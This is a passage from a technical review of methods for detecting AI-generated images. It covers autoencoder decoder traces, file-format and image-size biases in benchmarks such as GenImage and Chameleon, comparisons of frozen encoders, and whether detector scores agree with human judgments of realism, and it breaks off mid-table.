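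*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) introduces B-Free, a method that regenerates photographs with the denoiser as well as the autoencoder. It gives each photograph to a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that can redraw part of a picture, but marks no part for redrawing, so the model regenerates the same picture through its usual denoising steps. The regenerated images differ from the photographs even at low frequencies, meaning in broad shapes and shading, whereas plain autoencoder copies differ mainly in fine detail.

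A classifier trained on regenerated images averaged 81.4% balanced accuracy over ten test sets, compared with 80.7% for one trained on plain copies and 61.9% for one trained on images generated from descriptions of the photographs. So most of the gain came from matching the content, and the denoising steps added little. The denoising steps helped more when the training set also included images with one object replaced. Balanced accuracy was then 92.2% with regenerated images and 83.9% with plain copies, which suggests that the denoiser leaves traces in addition to the decoder's.

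### Where the trace is visible

Saugat Pandey designed *Déjà VAE* mainly to find out when the decoder's trace is present and what destroys it. The basic measurement involves no training:

1. Cut a square of at most 256 × 256 pixels from the centre of the image, without resizing it.
2. Copy the square with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.
3. Run the square and its copy through DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder that learned from unlabelled images. Its weights stay frozen.
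4. At a chosen layer, take the vector φ that summarises each whole image, and compute

s = −log(1 − cos(φ(x), φ(R(x))))

where cos is the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.90 gives a score of 2.3 and a similarity of 0.99 gives 4.6. The higher the score, the less the image changed and the more likely it is to be generated.

On GenImage, the AUROC averaged 0.78 at layer 16 but only 0.52, barely above chance, at the final layer. CLIP showed the same pattern, with 0.85 at layer 14 and 0.59 at the final layer. This is probably because the last layers mostly represent what a picture shows, which is the same in a photograph and its copy. A researcher who used only the final layer, as many detectors do, could conclude that the trace is almost absent.

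The results for individual generators at layer 16 largely fit the fixed-point explanation. The AUROC was 0.99 for Midjourney, 0.89 for each of the three generators that use Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder, and 0.47 for BigGAN, which has no autoencoder.

The intermediate layers of DINOv3 also avoid AEROBLADE's problem with blur. When Pandey blurred photographs until they had lost as much detail as their copies, a score based on pixel error almost always rated the blurred photographs as more likely to be generated than the originals (AUROC 0.98), while the score from layer 16 usually rated them as less likely (0.31). CLIP's intermediate layers did rate blurred photographs as more likely to be generated, so part of CLIP's higher score on GenImage comes from smoothness.

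### The trace of one particular decoder

Pandey copied the same images with eight autoencoders to find out whether the trace is common to all latent diffusion models. The images came from Synthbuster, a collection of pictures that nine generators made from descriptions of real photographs. For each generator, the test used 200 generated images and 200 photographs of the same sizes, and the threshold allowed 5% of the photographs to be flagged.

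The table gives the percentage of generated images detected. The first figure in each cell is for photographs shrunk to the size of the generated images, and the second is for photographs cropped to that size.

| Generator | Its own decoder | A near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5 / 100 | 21.0 / 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0 / 100 | 26.0 / 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0 / 94.5 | 16.0 / 42.0 |
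| SDXL | 100 / 100 | 7.0 / 30.5 |

The score detected 94% to 100% of a generator's images when computed with that generator's own decoder, but 7% to 42% when computed with a near-identical one. The decoder of Stable Diffusion 2 is a fine-tuned version of the decoder in versions 1.3 and 1.4, and all three versions use the same encoder, yet the score easily distinguishes the two decoders' outputs.

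The SDXL result needs some caution because Pandey's original prediction failed. The autoencoder chosen in advance detected only 7% of SDXL's images. Pandey then found that the official release contains two versions of the autoencoder with slightly different weights, and the other version detected all the images. This explanation came after the failure, but a jump from 7% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

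A high detection rate isn't enough to identify the decoder that made an image, however. With cropped photographs, the first SDXL autoencoder also detected 81% of images from Stable Diffusion 2, though that model's own decoder did better. With shrunk photographs, none of the eight autoencoders came close to the results in the table for DALL-E 3. The decoder OpenAI has released for DALL-E 3 detected 34.5%. It adds random noise, so even if it is the right decoder, it might not return the same image twice.

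### A detector that never sees a generated image

The score alone catches only 43.6% of GenImage's generated images at a 5% false-alarm rate, so Pandey also trained a small classifier on DINOv3's intermediate layers (8 to 18). It learned from 5,000 photographs, each used in three forms:

- the photograph itself, labelled real
- its autoencoder copy, labelled fake
- a blurred version that has lost as much detail as the copy, also labelled real.

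All three go through the same JPEG compression, so the file format gives nothing away.

Training includes blurred photographs because a copy is smoother than its original, and without them the classifier could learn that smooth images are fake. When Pandey left them out, detection on GenImage rose from 87.5% to 92.8%, but false alarms on slightly blurred photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%. In a second version of the classifier, which receives both the image and its copy, false alarms rose from 4.0% to 39.9%. The small gain in detection does not justify this many false alarms.

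The 87.5% is slightly higher than the 85.3% caught by a rival classifier that uses the same encoder and was trained on 162,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pandey's version caught about 99% of images from both versions of Stable Diffusion and from Wukong. It also caught 84% of BigGAN's images and 67% of ADM's, although neither generator has an autoencoder. Pandey concludes that the classifier must be detecting some other difference in these images, so the decoder's trace can't account for all of the 87.5%.

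The trace is fragile. Shrinking the images to three quarters of their size and saving them again as JPEGs lowered detection by 22.5 points for the version that receives only the image and by 19.0 points for the one that also receives the copy. A mild blur lowered it by 26.8 and 22.5 points, respectively, while the rival lost no more than about 8 points from either treatment. Resizing recalculates every pixel from its neighbours, so the decoder could no longer have produced the result. Blur lowers detection because training teaches the classifier that blurred images without a decoder's trace are real.

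On Chameleon, the collection of convincing web images that was hard for LATTE, the image-only version caught 33.9% of the generated images and the rival caught 84.0%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of layers, since the same classifier caught 61.2% when it used DINOv3's final layer. Pictures online are commonly resized and compressed, but training on images altered in these ways did not help on Chameleon.

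### The trace has little to do with realism

An autoencoder copy of a photograph shows a real scene and looks almost exactly like the original, yet Pandey's image-only classifier flagged 97.6% of such copies as generated. Nebioglu and colleagues found that an existing detector trained on fully generated images labelled 91% of such copies fake.

They also studied inpainting, in which a diffusion model redraws only a selected part of a photograph. The whole picture passes through the decoder, so the background changes slightly too. According to their analysis, the autoencoder causes 97% of the shift in the background's frequencies. When they pasted the original pixels back around the redrawn part, the detector's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 55.4%, and two commercial detection services fell from above 90% to about 55%, even though all the generated content was still in the picture. Replacing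 the generated content with real content changed the share of images labelled fake by only about one percentage point.

People may notice the decoder's effect slightly. In a study with 153 participants, accuracy at recognising inpainted images fell from 63.8% to 56.2% after the original background was restored. The decoder sometimes distorts small details, such as the area around an eye, which could have helped participants recognise some images. But the effect was much smaller on people than on the detectors.

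Some differences between generated images and photographs therefore come from how the file was made, regardless of what the picture looks like. A detector that relies on these differences would flag even a real portrait photograph that someone had passed through an autoencoder.

### When Stable Diffusion processes its own images

The decoder's trace could help explain why the features of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separated real from generated objects so well for Bonechi and colleagues. Two of their generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, use the same autoencoder as the model that computed the features. A linear probe that had learned the trace of one decoder would fail on other generators, as theirs largely did. The other two generators, Midjourney and DALL-E 3, may not be independent of Stable Diffusion either. DALL-E 3 generates in Stable Diffusion's latent space but has its own decoder, and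 Pandey detected 91% of Midjourney 5's images using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.

However, this is unlikely to be the main explanation. A photograph and its copy differ mostly in fine detail that the encoder discards, so their latents should be almost the same. The fixed-point effect supports this, since a second pass could hardly return the same image if the encoder had produced a very different latent. Most of the trace that Pandey measured in pixels should therefore disappear before it reaches the denoiser, although a linear probe could still use a small, consistent remainder.

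The denoiser's traces are more likely to survive encoding. When the encoder compresses an image from Stable Diffusion, it recovers approximately the latent that the denoiser produced. If these latents differ statistically from those of photographs, the features could show it, especially since Bonechi and colleagues added practically no noise. The low-frequency differences that Guillaro and colleagues reported are evidence of such traces. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) provides further evidence from an experiment that regenerated photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 to varying depths. As the depth increased, a detector's score rose sharply well before the pictures had visibly degraded. These traces measure realism no better than the decoder's do, because the pictures still looked like the original photographs when the score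 rose.

Results from other encoders also show that detection doesn't depend on the decoder's mark. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that simple classifiers on general-purpose encoders detect generated images well but do poorly on autoencoder copies. Pandey saw the same pattern. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 flagged only 15% to 25% of the copies.

Another check is to test images from generators that have no autoencoder. *Who Made This?* (Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini, 2025) applied nearest neighbours to Stable Diffusion 1.5 features of images from all eight GenImage generators, including BigGAN, GLIDE and ADM, which have no latent decoder to leave traces. It reported better detection of unfamiliar generators than earlier methods. But the method resizes every image to 512 × 512, and GenImage's images range from 128 to 1,024 pixels across, so the features may reflect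 how much each image was enlarged or shrunk.

To help measure how much the decoder contributes to the accuracy of a probe trained on photographs and generated images, researchers could pass photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder once, extract features from the copies, and give them to the probe. If the probe labelled most of the copies as generated, its accuracy would depend heavily on the decoder. If it labelled them as real, its accuracy would have to come from something else, such as the denoiser, the prompts or the way the images were collected.

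## File format, image size and rival encoders as checks on the results

A probe can separate photographs from generated images by detecting the decoder's trace, without responding to how the images look. High accuracy could also have two more ordinary explanations. The people who built the dataset may have saved or resized the two kinds of image differently, so that a classifier only has to recognise the processing. Or the task may be so easy that any strong image encoder would do as well, in which case the result is no evidence that diffusion features are special.

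### Compression and size in GenImage

A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much it loses. A PNG file keeps every pixel exactly. GenImage's photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and its generated images are PNGs. The generated images are square and come in only four sizes: 128 pixels a side for BigGAN; 256 for ADM, GLIDE and VQDM; 512 for Wukong and both versions of Stable Diffusion; and 1,024 for Midjourney. The photographs vary in size, but most have sides of 450 to 550 pixels.

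In *Fake or JPEG?*, Patrick Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors exploit these differences. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the raw benchmark and then compressed the test images to JPEG quality 95. Accuracy averaged only 53.9% over all pairs of training and test generators. Nearly all the errors were generated images that the network now classified as real.

A detector trained on Midjourney's images had learned to treat compression itself as a sign of a real photograph. When tested on uncompressed photographs of faces, it accepted 80.5% as real when they were PNGs, 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression could not have caused this rise by erasing generators' traces, because the photographs had none.

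Image size had a similar effect. Even after the researchers removed the difference in compression, a detector trained on BigGAN's tiny images recognised most photographs but failed on very small ones. A detector trained on Midjourney did worse on large photographs. One trained on Stable Diffusion showed no clear trend, probably because Stable Diffusion's images are about as large as a typical photograph in the benchmark.

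Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on corrected data. They kept only photographs at JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. Average accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Next they also matched size, using photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels and images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. They also balanced the number of images in each ImageNet class. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average cross-generator accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

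The improvement surprised the researchers, because every generator in the benchmark shares the compression cue, so relying on it should have helped detectors work across generators. They suggest that a detector without this shortcut has to learn more durable traces. They also point out that diffusion models trained on JPEGs can imitate compression marks. A biased detector may therefore be learning to tell real marks from imitated ones, which may not work on other generators.

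Transfer from Stable Diffusion to Wukong instead fell by about 7 points. Because the two generators produce images of the same size, the original benchmark had overstated how well detectors transferred between them. An uncorrected GenImage score can be too high or too low, depending on which generators are compared.

Grommelt and colleagues list five other collections with the same problem as GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. These include the collections used to test DIRE and the detector of Ojha and colleagues. In one of the five, the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and then saved as PNGs. Matching format and size still leaves other differences. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION, while GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to tell one collection's style from the other's.

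### Width in Chameleon and size matching in Synthbuster

Chameleon is meant to test detectors under realistic conditions, and LATTE reached only 63.8% on it after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pandey found that all 14,863 photographs in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is. Width alone is therefore enough to classify all but one of the images correctly. The published description gives a range of 720p to 4K, but no photograph in the released files has a short side of 720 pixels or more. The photographs may be previews saved at a fixed width.

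To measure how much detectors gain from this shortcut, Pandey gave every generated image the shape and size of a randomly chosen photograph and saved it with the same JPEG settings. This removes the shortcut but adds a round of processing to each generated image, which could hurt detection by itself. Pandey therefore also made a control version with the same amount of resizing and compression that kept each image's proportions.

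*Déjà VAE* used SimLBR, a classifier trained on 162,000 Stable Diffusion images, as its rival method. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SimLBR caught 84.0% of the original generated images and 75.8% of the size-matched ones. Processing accounted for 5.8 points of the drop, and losing the size shortcut accounted for 2.4. The other detectors also lost between 5 and 11 points to processing and at most 4 to the loss of the shortcut. They all resize or crop each image to a fixed square first, so width is not a direct input. A detector that used an image's dimensions or proportions could exploit the shortcut fully.

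Synthbuster avoids the format problem because its photographs and generated images are both free of JPEG compression, which is why Guillaro and colleagues chose it for their tests. But its photographs are camera files about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide, and its generated images are much smaller. To match the sizes, researchers can shrink the photographs, which keeps the whole scene but resamples every pixel, or crop them, which leaves the pixels untouched but keeps only a small part of the scene.

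Whether the photographs were shrunk or cropped reversed the ranking of two detectors. With shrunk photographs, Pandey's classifier, trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies, detected 84.5% of the generated images, 4.4 points more than SimLBR. With cropped photographs, it detected 68.2%, 9.7 points less than SimLBR. The generated images, training and false-alarm target were the same in both cases. SimLBR's detection rate changed by only 2.4 points.

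The sensitivity came from the encoder layers that the classifier used. An earlier version, which used only the final layer of the same encoder, detected 85.7% with shrunk photographs and 86.3% with cropped ones. Pandey scored that version on Synthbuster after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The main classifier's score changed by about 16 points between the two ways of matching sizes, which is more than its lead or its deficit against SimLBR. A comparison that uses only one of them could easily rank the wrong classifier first.

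### The missing control for Stable Diffusion's features

Bonechi and colleagues took their photographs from COCO and Pascal VOC and their generated images from GenImage and ImagiNet. The photographs in COCO and Pascal VOC are JPEGs, usually 500 or 640 pixels on the longer side, while GenImage's generated images are PNGs. Before extracting features, the researchers resized everything to 512 × 512, which leaves Stable Diffusion's images unchanged, halves the width and height of Midjourney's, and stretches or squeezes the photographs. The paper describes no step to match compression or original size.

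A size cue would explain why the linear probe transferred better between Midjourney and DALL-E 3 than to or from Stable Diffusion. Midjourney and DALL-E 3 both generate images of 1,024 pixels or more, so the resizing would have shrunk both. Grommelt and colleagues also found that detectors in GenImage transferred best between generators with similar image sizes. But size can't explain all the results, because nearest neighbours transferred best between Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, whose images differ in size.

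The study has no control in which photographs and generated images go through identical processing. Such a control would save every image as a JPEG at one quality and give both groups the same dimensions before the resize to 512 × 512. It would match the dimensions by shrinking images in one run and cropping them in another. If a probe retrained on these images still scored near 99%, neither format nor size could explain the original result. If it scored 85%, for example, the 14-point drop would roughly measure how much the original probe's accuracy depended on file handling.

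A quicker test, which needs no retraining, is to re-save only the generated test images as JPEGs and run the existing probe on them. If it then classified many of them as real, it might be relying on compression. However, as in Grommelt and colleagues' first test, compression might also have removed genuine traces of generation.

Another useful check would be to train a probe to separate COCO photographs from Pascal VOC photographs. Both sets are real, so any accuracy above chance would come from differences in how people chose, framed and saved the pictures. An accuracy of 95% would show that these features depend strongly on which collection an image comes from, and the 99% accuracy at separating real from generated images would be much less impressive.

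### Other encoders on the same images

Bonechi and colleagues checked whether other networks could do the same job. They extracted whole-image features from four other encoders and trained a linear probe on each, using both their main set of 4,037 images and the larger set of 32,000. Two of the encoders were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. The other two were convolutional networks.

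| Encoder | Accuracy, main set | Accuracy, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.85% | 98.92% |
| CLIP | 97.55% | 97.44% |
| DINO | 94.74% | 94.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.45% | 93.79% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.80% | 92.09% |

On the main set, Stable Diffusion's features lead CLIP's by about eight images out of some 600. On the larger set, the lead is about 70 out of 4,800 if the researchers split the data in the same proportions, which is too large to attribute to chance. So Stable Diffusion's features are better than CLIP's on these images.

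However, a ResNet-50 reaches 93% even though it wasn't designed to detect generated images. Almost any competent image network can therefore achieve most of the separation. The diffusion features reduce the number of errors from about 40 to 7. They may respond to traces of generation that the other networks miss, or they may respond more strongly to compression and resizing. The uncorrected data can't distinguish between these explanations.

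The comparison also favours Stable Diffusion in two ways. Its features came from the two layers that had done best in earlier tests on the same data, and its rivals, CLIP and DINO, are old, both dating from 2021. In the group's other paper, *Who Made This?*, Bonechi and colleagues compare the same kinds of encoder on GenImage and again report that Stable Diffusion did better. There they used only the last layer of CLIP and DINO, but chose Stable Diffusion's layer by searching the U-Net for the highest average accuracy across all eight generators. That search used images from the generators that were supposed to be unfamiliar, although not the final test images.

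### Newer encoders on unfamiliar generators

General-purpose encoders have improved a great deal since 2021. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Yue Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on the final features of several frozen encoders, using only GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and the matching photographs. They then tested the probes on all eight GenImage generators and on web images. The first two columns below show their accuracy. The last column is from *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, in which Davide Cozzolino and colleagues trained similar probes on the corrected version of GenImage. They tested on ten generators, nine of which were not in the training data, with photographs from a different source.

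| Frozen encoder | GenImage | Chameleon | AUROC, ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | 76.6% | 64.4% | 0.926 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 93.0% | 0.969 |
| SigLIP 2 | 94.5% | 85.9% | – |
| Perception Encoder | 93.8% | 95.9% | – |
| DINOv2 | 85.2% | 60.8% | – |
| DINOv3 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 0.988 |

These cross-generator results are far better than the 53% to 66% that Bonechi and colleagues achieved with a linear probe, and better than the 77% to 88% they achieved with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained on over 300,000 images instead of a few thousand, and GenImage's photographs and generated images share 1,000 subjects. But no published figure suggests that Stable Diffusion's features transfer better than DINOv3's or Perception Encoder's.

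GenImage's format bias could have inflated the results in the first column, because Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the benchmark's files. The bias can't easily explain the second column's results, since nearly all of Chameleon's files, real and generated, are JPEGs at quality 75. The last column is the best controlled, because the training images had been corrected.

The older encoders did much worse, so using a general-purpose encoder isn't enough. Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2025), in *AI-Generated Image Detection*, retested ten detectors on seven datasets. The frozen-CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues averaged 89.6% accuracy on a collection made mostly by GANs, but only 64.5% and 67.9% on two collections from diffusion models. On the second of these its average precision was 92.4%, so it ranked generated images above real ones fairly well, but its cutoff for separating them was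 in the wrong place.

Zhou and colleagues think the newer encoders do better because they were trained on web images collected after generated pictures had become common. To test this, they compared DINOv3 with a version of the same network trained on 493 million satellite images, none of them generated. The satellite version averaged 70.6% on GenImage and detected only 12.1% of Chameleon's generated images, compared with 89.5% for the web version. They call this proof, but the satellite training data also lacked ordinary photographs of people, animals and rooms. The satellite version may have failed more because the subjects were unfamiliar than because it was trained without generated images.

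Cozzolino and colleagues also show that an encoder can help detect a generator's images without direct exposure to that generator. The largest DINOv3, released in 2025, reached an AUROC of 1.00 on two later generators, PixelDiT (November 2025) and Scale-RAE (January 2026). The researchers argue that the encoders respond to discrepancies in broad and medium-sized patterns, which survive compression and resizing better than fine detail does. If they are right, probes on these encoders are also less likely to depend on the file-format shortcut.

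The two papers report opposite effects of fine-tuning, which may be because they used different versions of GenImage. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3's own weights on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, its accuracy on Chameleon fell from 91.4% to between 72% and 80%. When Cozzolino and colleagues did something similar, the average AUROC rose from 0.988 to 0.995. Zhou and colleagues used the raw GenImage files, from which a fine-tuned network could learn to recognise compression, while Cozzolino and colleagues used the corrected ones. The test images also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

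### Intermediate layers of ordinary encoders

Bonechi and colleagues chose among the layers of Stable Diffusion, so a fair comparison would also choose among the layers of rival encoders. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, show how much the choice of layer can affect the results. They blur an image slightly, run both versions through frozen CLIP, and measure the cosine similarity of their features at each layer. They assume that blur changes a generated image's features more than a photograph's, so they treat low similarity as a sign that the image is generated. They use a sample of GenImage's training images only to find the layer that works best, which was layer 13 of 24.

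The average AUROC on GenImage was 0.930. RIGID, a similar method that uses added noise and the final layer of an encoder, reached 0.813 in the same tests. The same layer also worked on Forensics Small, which has 278,000 generated images from 4,803 generators. The AUROC there was 0.891, compared with 0.847 for the best of the trained baseline detectors. This is the more convincing result because nobody had tuned the method on that collection.

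The GenImage scores call for more caution because some of the method's success on small images may come from their size. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 for the four generators whose images are 256 pixels or smaller, and between 0.80 and 0.93 for the four with larger images. A small generated image and a larger photograph are resized by different amounts before they enter CLIP, which affects how much detail is left for the blur to remove.

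The best layer depends on the benchmark and on what the classifier has learned to detect, and it isn't always a middle one. With Pandey's trained classifier, DINOv3's middle layers detected 8 percentage points more of GenImage's generated images than the final layer, but the final layer was far better on Chameleon. A single layer chosen on one dataset is therefore a poor basis for ranking encoders. A proper test of diffusion features would use one set of generators to choose a layer for each encoder and another to compare the encoders.

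### Photographs that have only passed through an autoencoder

Probes on newer encoders rarely flag photographs that have only been passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder. Zhou and colleagues tested them on photographs processed by the autoencoder of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 with no denoising, and the probes flagged between 0.4% and 17% of these copies as generated. DINOv3, the best probe on GenImage, flagged 3.0%, 7.9% and 0.4% respectively. DDA, a detector trained on such copies, flagged 94.9%, 99.7% and 68.2%. Cozzolino and colleagues found much the same with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their DINOv3 probe accepted 97.9% of photographs as real before this processing and 95.5% after it.

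Pandey found that classifiers miss the copies partly because of how they are trained. Classifiers on the final layer of DINOv3 flagged at most 25% of the copies after training on generated images, but 50% after training on copies. The final layer therefore retains some of the decoder's trace, but training doesn't push a classifier to use it when the training images are easier to tell apart in other ways.

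*Simplicity Prevails* lists this as a limitation, which is reasonable if the goal is to detect whether software has altered a file. For judging realism, it is closer to an advantage, because a measure of realism should rate a photograph and its copy about equally.

The same probes detected only 45% to 62% of photographs in which a diffusion model had redrawn one region, depending on the encoder and the editing method. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to pooling, since the untouched part of the picture dominates the average. Bonechi and colleagues' probe did far better on edited regions, but it had masks showing where every edit was, which a detector in ordinary use would not have.

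## Whether real-or-generated classifiers agree with human judges

Classifiers can separate photographs from generated images with well over 90% accuracy, at least on data similar to their training data. Their scores can serve as realism ratings only if the images they more confidently label as generated also look less realistic to people. Several studies have tested this, and most found no dependable link between classifier scores and human judgments.

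### How often people mistake generated images for real ones

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) report the largest human study in this area, which tested whether FID and similar scores rank generators as people would. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of faces or a set of bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training collection, and judged whether it was real or fake. A model's human error rate is the share of images that participants got wrong, so a higher rate means more convincing images. The study collected 207,000 answers, enough to separate most of the models statistically.

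Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation, outside CIFAR-10, between a lower FID and a higher human error rate in telling real images from generated ones, as there would be if FID matched human judgment. Diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did on every dataset except faces, where the rates were equal, but GANs often had the lower FID.

Most of the mismatch between FID and human judgments came from Inception, the image classifier FID uses. When Stein and colleagues kept the features fixed and changed the distance formula, the ranking of models hardly changed. When they kept the Fréchet formula and replaced Inception, agreement with people improved a great deal for some encoders, including DINOv2, a large CLIP model and a masked autoencoder. They recommended DINOv2, partly because of maps showing which parts of an image affect the distance most. For face images, the parts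 that most affected the distance with Inception were typically outside the face, while DINOv2 responded to the main objects and the overall layout.

FID also rewards variety, which people can't judge from single images, so the most convincing models might have had poor FIDs because their images were less varied. Stein and colleagues found that this didn't explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments on ImageNet. GigaGAN, for example, matched the variety of the training images less well than most diffusion models, yet had a better FID. But variety affects the DINOv2 distance too. When the team made a diffusion transformer follow its class labels more strictly, its images fooled people more often but became less varied, and the DINOv2 distance got worse.

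All of these models are now old. None of the nine encoders in the study was a diffusion model, so the study provides no evidence for or against diffusion features. Researchers kept using FID, and in later work on ImageNet generators it sometimes agreed with people when classifiers did not.

### Classifiers on generators that look alike

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains ordinary image classifiers to tell two sources of images apart. For ImageNet, it trains three networks from scratch (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S) on 100,000 images from each source and tests them on 50,000 from each. As a check, it also gives the networks two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy stays at about 50%, which is chance level.

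They then chose two pairs of generators. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 are transformers with nearly the same FID, but they differ in design, training and sampling. EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL are the smallest and largest models in one family, with the same design and training but clearly different FIDs. Nineteen graduate students with machine-learning experience judged 32 pairs of images for each comparison on large 4K screens, and could zoom in.

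| Sources to tell apart | FID | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 | 99.95% | 99.89% | 98.06% | Well below the classifiers |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 2.29 and 2.27 | 99.66% | 97.59% | 86.13% | Close to guessing |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 2.91 and 1.81 | 74.91% | 57.35% | 59.57% | About level with the classifiers |

The classifiers easily separated images from U-ViT and DiT, which people couldn't tell apart. They had much more trouble separating the EDM2 models, even though one has a clearly better FID, and people did about as well as the classifiers there. You et al. conclude that classifiers conflict with both FID and human judgment. FID and human judgment agree with each other in these two comparisons, since by either measure there is little difference between U-ViT and DiT and some difference between the EDM2 models.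 This doesn't contradict Stein et al., whose main complaint was that FID favours GANs over diffusion models, because all four generators here are diffusion models.

The human results are less reliable than the classifier results. With 19 people and 32 pairs, the study could detect a large gap but not one of a few points. The task also changed between comparisons. The students picked the real image in the first, the DiT image in the second (with examples from both models to refer to) and the better-looking image in the third. "About level" in the last row therefore compares how often people preferred the larger model's image with how often a classifier identified the right model.

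The classifiers' accuracy depends little on what the pictures show. ResNet-50 still separated photographs from U-ViT images with 99.78% accuracy when it received only the central 16 × 16 pixels, which is 1/256 of the picture and too little for a person to recognise most objects. It did poorly only when You and colleagues filtered out everything except the broadest shapes and shading. The paper describes no step to match the compression of the photographs and the generated images, so part of the accuracy in the first row may come from differences in compression. That is less likely to explain the second row, where both sources are generators. But the two generators differ in several ways, and a small difference in their decoders might be enough to tell their images apart, given how easily Pandey's score distinguished near-identical decoders.

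A classifier's accuracy measures how different two sets of images are, not which set is better. Theis gives the exact relation for an ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of images from both sources:

best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same group of images. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap. ResNet-50's 99.66% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.99 between U-ViT and DiT, and its 74.91% implies at least about 0.50 between the EDM2 models. Swapping the two generators would give the same numbers, so they don't indicate which generator's images are more realistic.

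Comparing each generator with photographs does not solve this problem, because the accuracies are then too close to 100% to rank the generators. You et al. also tested StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with an FID of 2.30. ResNet-50 separated it from photographs slightly less accurately than it separated U-ViT (99.69% against 99.95%), while ViT-S separated StyleGAN-XL more accurately (99.95% against 98.06%). Which generator appears more realistic therefore depends on the classifier.

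The classifier's training matters even more. On the tiny CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 99.92% in separating photographs from U-ViT's output, while the same network trained from scratch reached 56.70%. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) also found that detection depends on the classifier's size, the image resolution and the complexity of the dataset. Detectability therefore depends on both the image and the classifier, whereas how an image looks to people does not depend on the classifier.

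### Whether better-looking images are harder to detect

The studies so far compare whole generators. A realism score would also have to work for individual images, where one might expect the best-looking ones to be the hardest to detect as generated.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Are High-Quality AI-Generated Images More Difficult for Models to Detect?*, scored images from recent text-to-image generators with preference models, which are networks trained to predict which images people like better. Images with higher scores tended to be easier for existing detectors to spot. Short prompts gave images that scored higher and were easier to detect. Strong colour saturation, high contrast, rich texture and simple structure also went with higher scores and easier detection. The researchers improved existing detectors by feeding them the patches of an image that their analysis predicted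 would be easiest to classify. Their test collection is called AIGI-Quality-Paradox.

However, preference scores don't measure realism. People may prefer a vivid, high-contrast sunset to a dull one even if the vivid one looks less like an ordinary photograph. If detectors also respond to vividness, the result isn't much of a paradox.

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The researchers built a collection of 1.43 million images, combining photographs with images from 42 text-to-image generators whose prompts were based on descriptions of real images. They sorted the images in its hardest part by LAION aesthetic score, an automatic rating of attractiveness, and tested 16 detectors on each fifth. From the least to the most attractive fifth, the share of generated images that detectors missed fell from 58.4% to 45.0%, but the share of real images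 they wrongly flagged rose from 8.8% to 16.0%. When the researchers gave every generator equal weight, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.77.

The detectors were thus more likely to label any attractive picture as generated, including real ones. Counting only the generated images they caught would make attractive images seem easier to detect, although the detectors were no better at telling them apart from equally attractive photographs. This may explain part of Xiao and colleagues' result, but not necessarily all of it, because aesthetic and preference scores measure different things. Their correlation across the generators in REALIS was −0.04.

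Gushchin and colleagues also compared detectability with preference directly. For each pair of generators, they took about 13,000 prompts for which both had produced images and recorded how often each generator's image scored higher on three preference models. For three of the generators in the hardest part, the table shows the average share of comparisons won and the average AUROC of the 16 detectors.

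| Generator | Comparisons won | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-I1-Full | 80.6% | 0.83 |
| Kandinsky 5 | 67.9% | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo | 54.0% | 0.93 |

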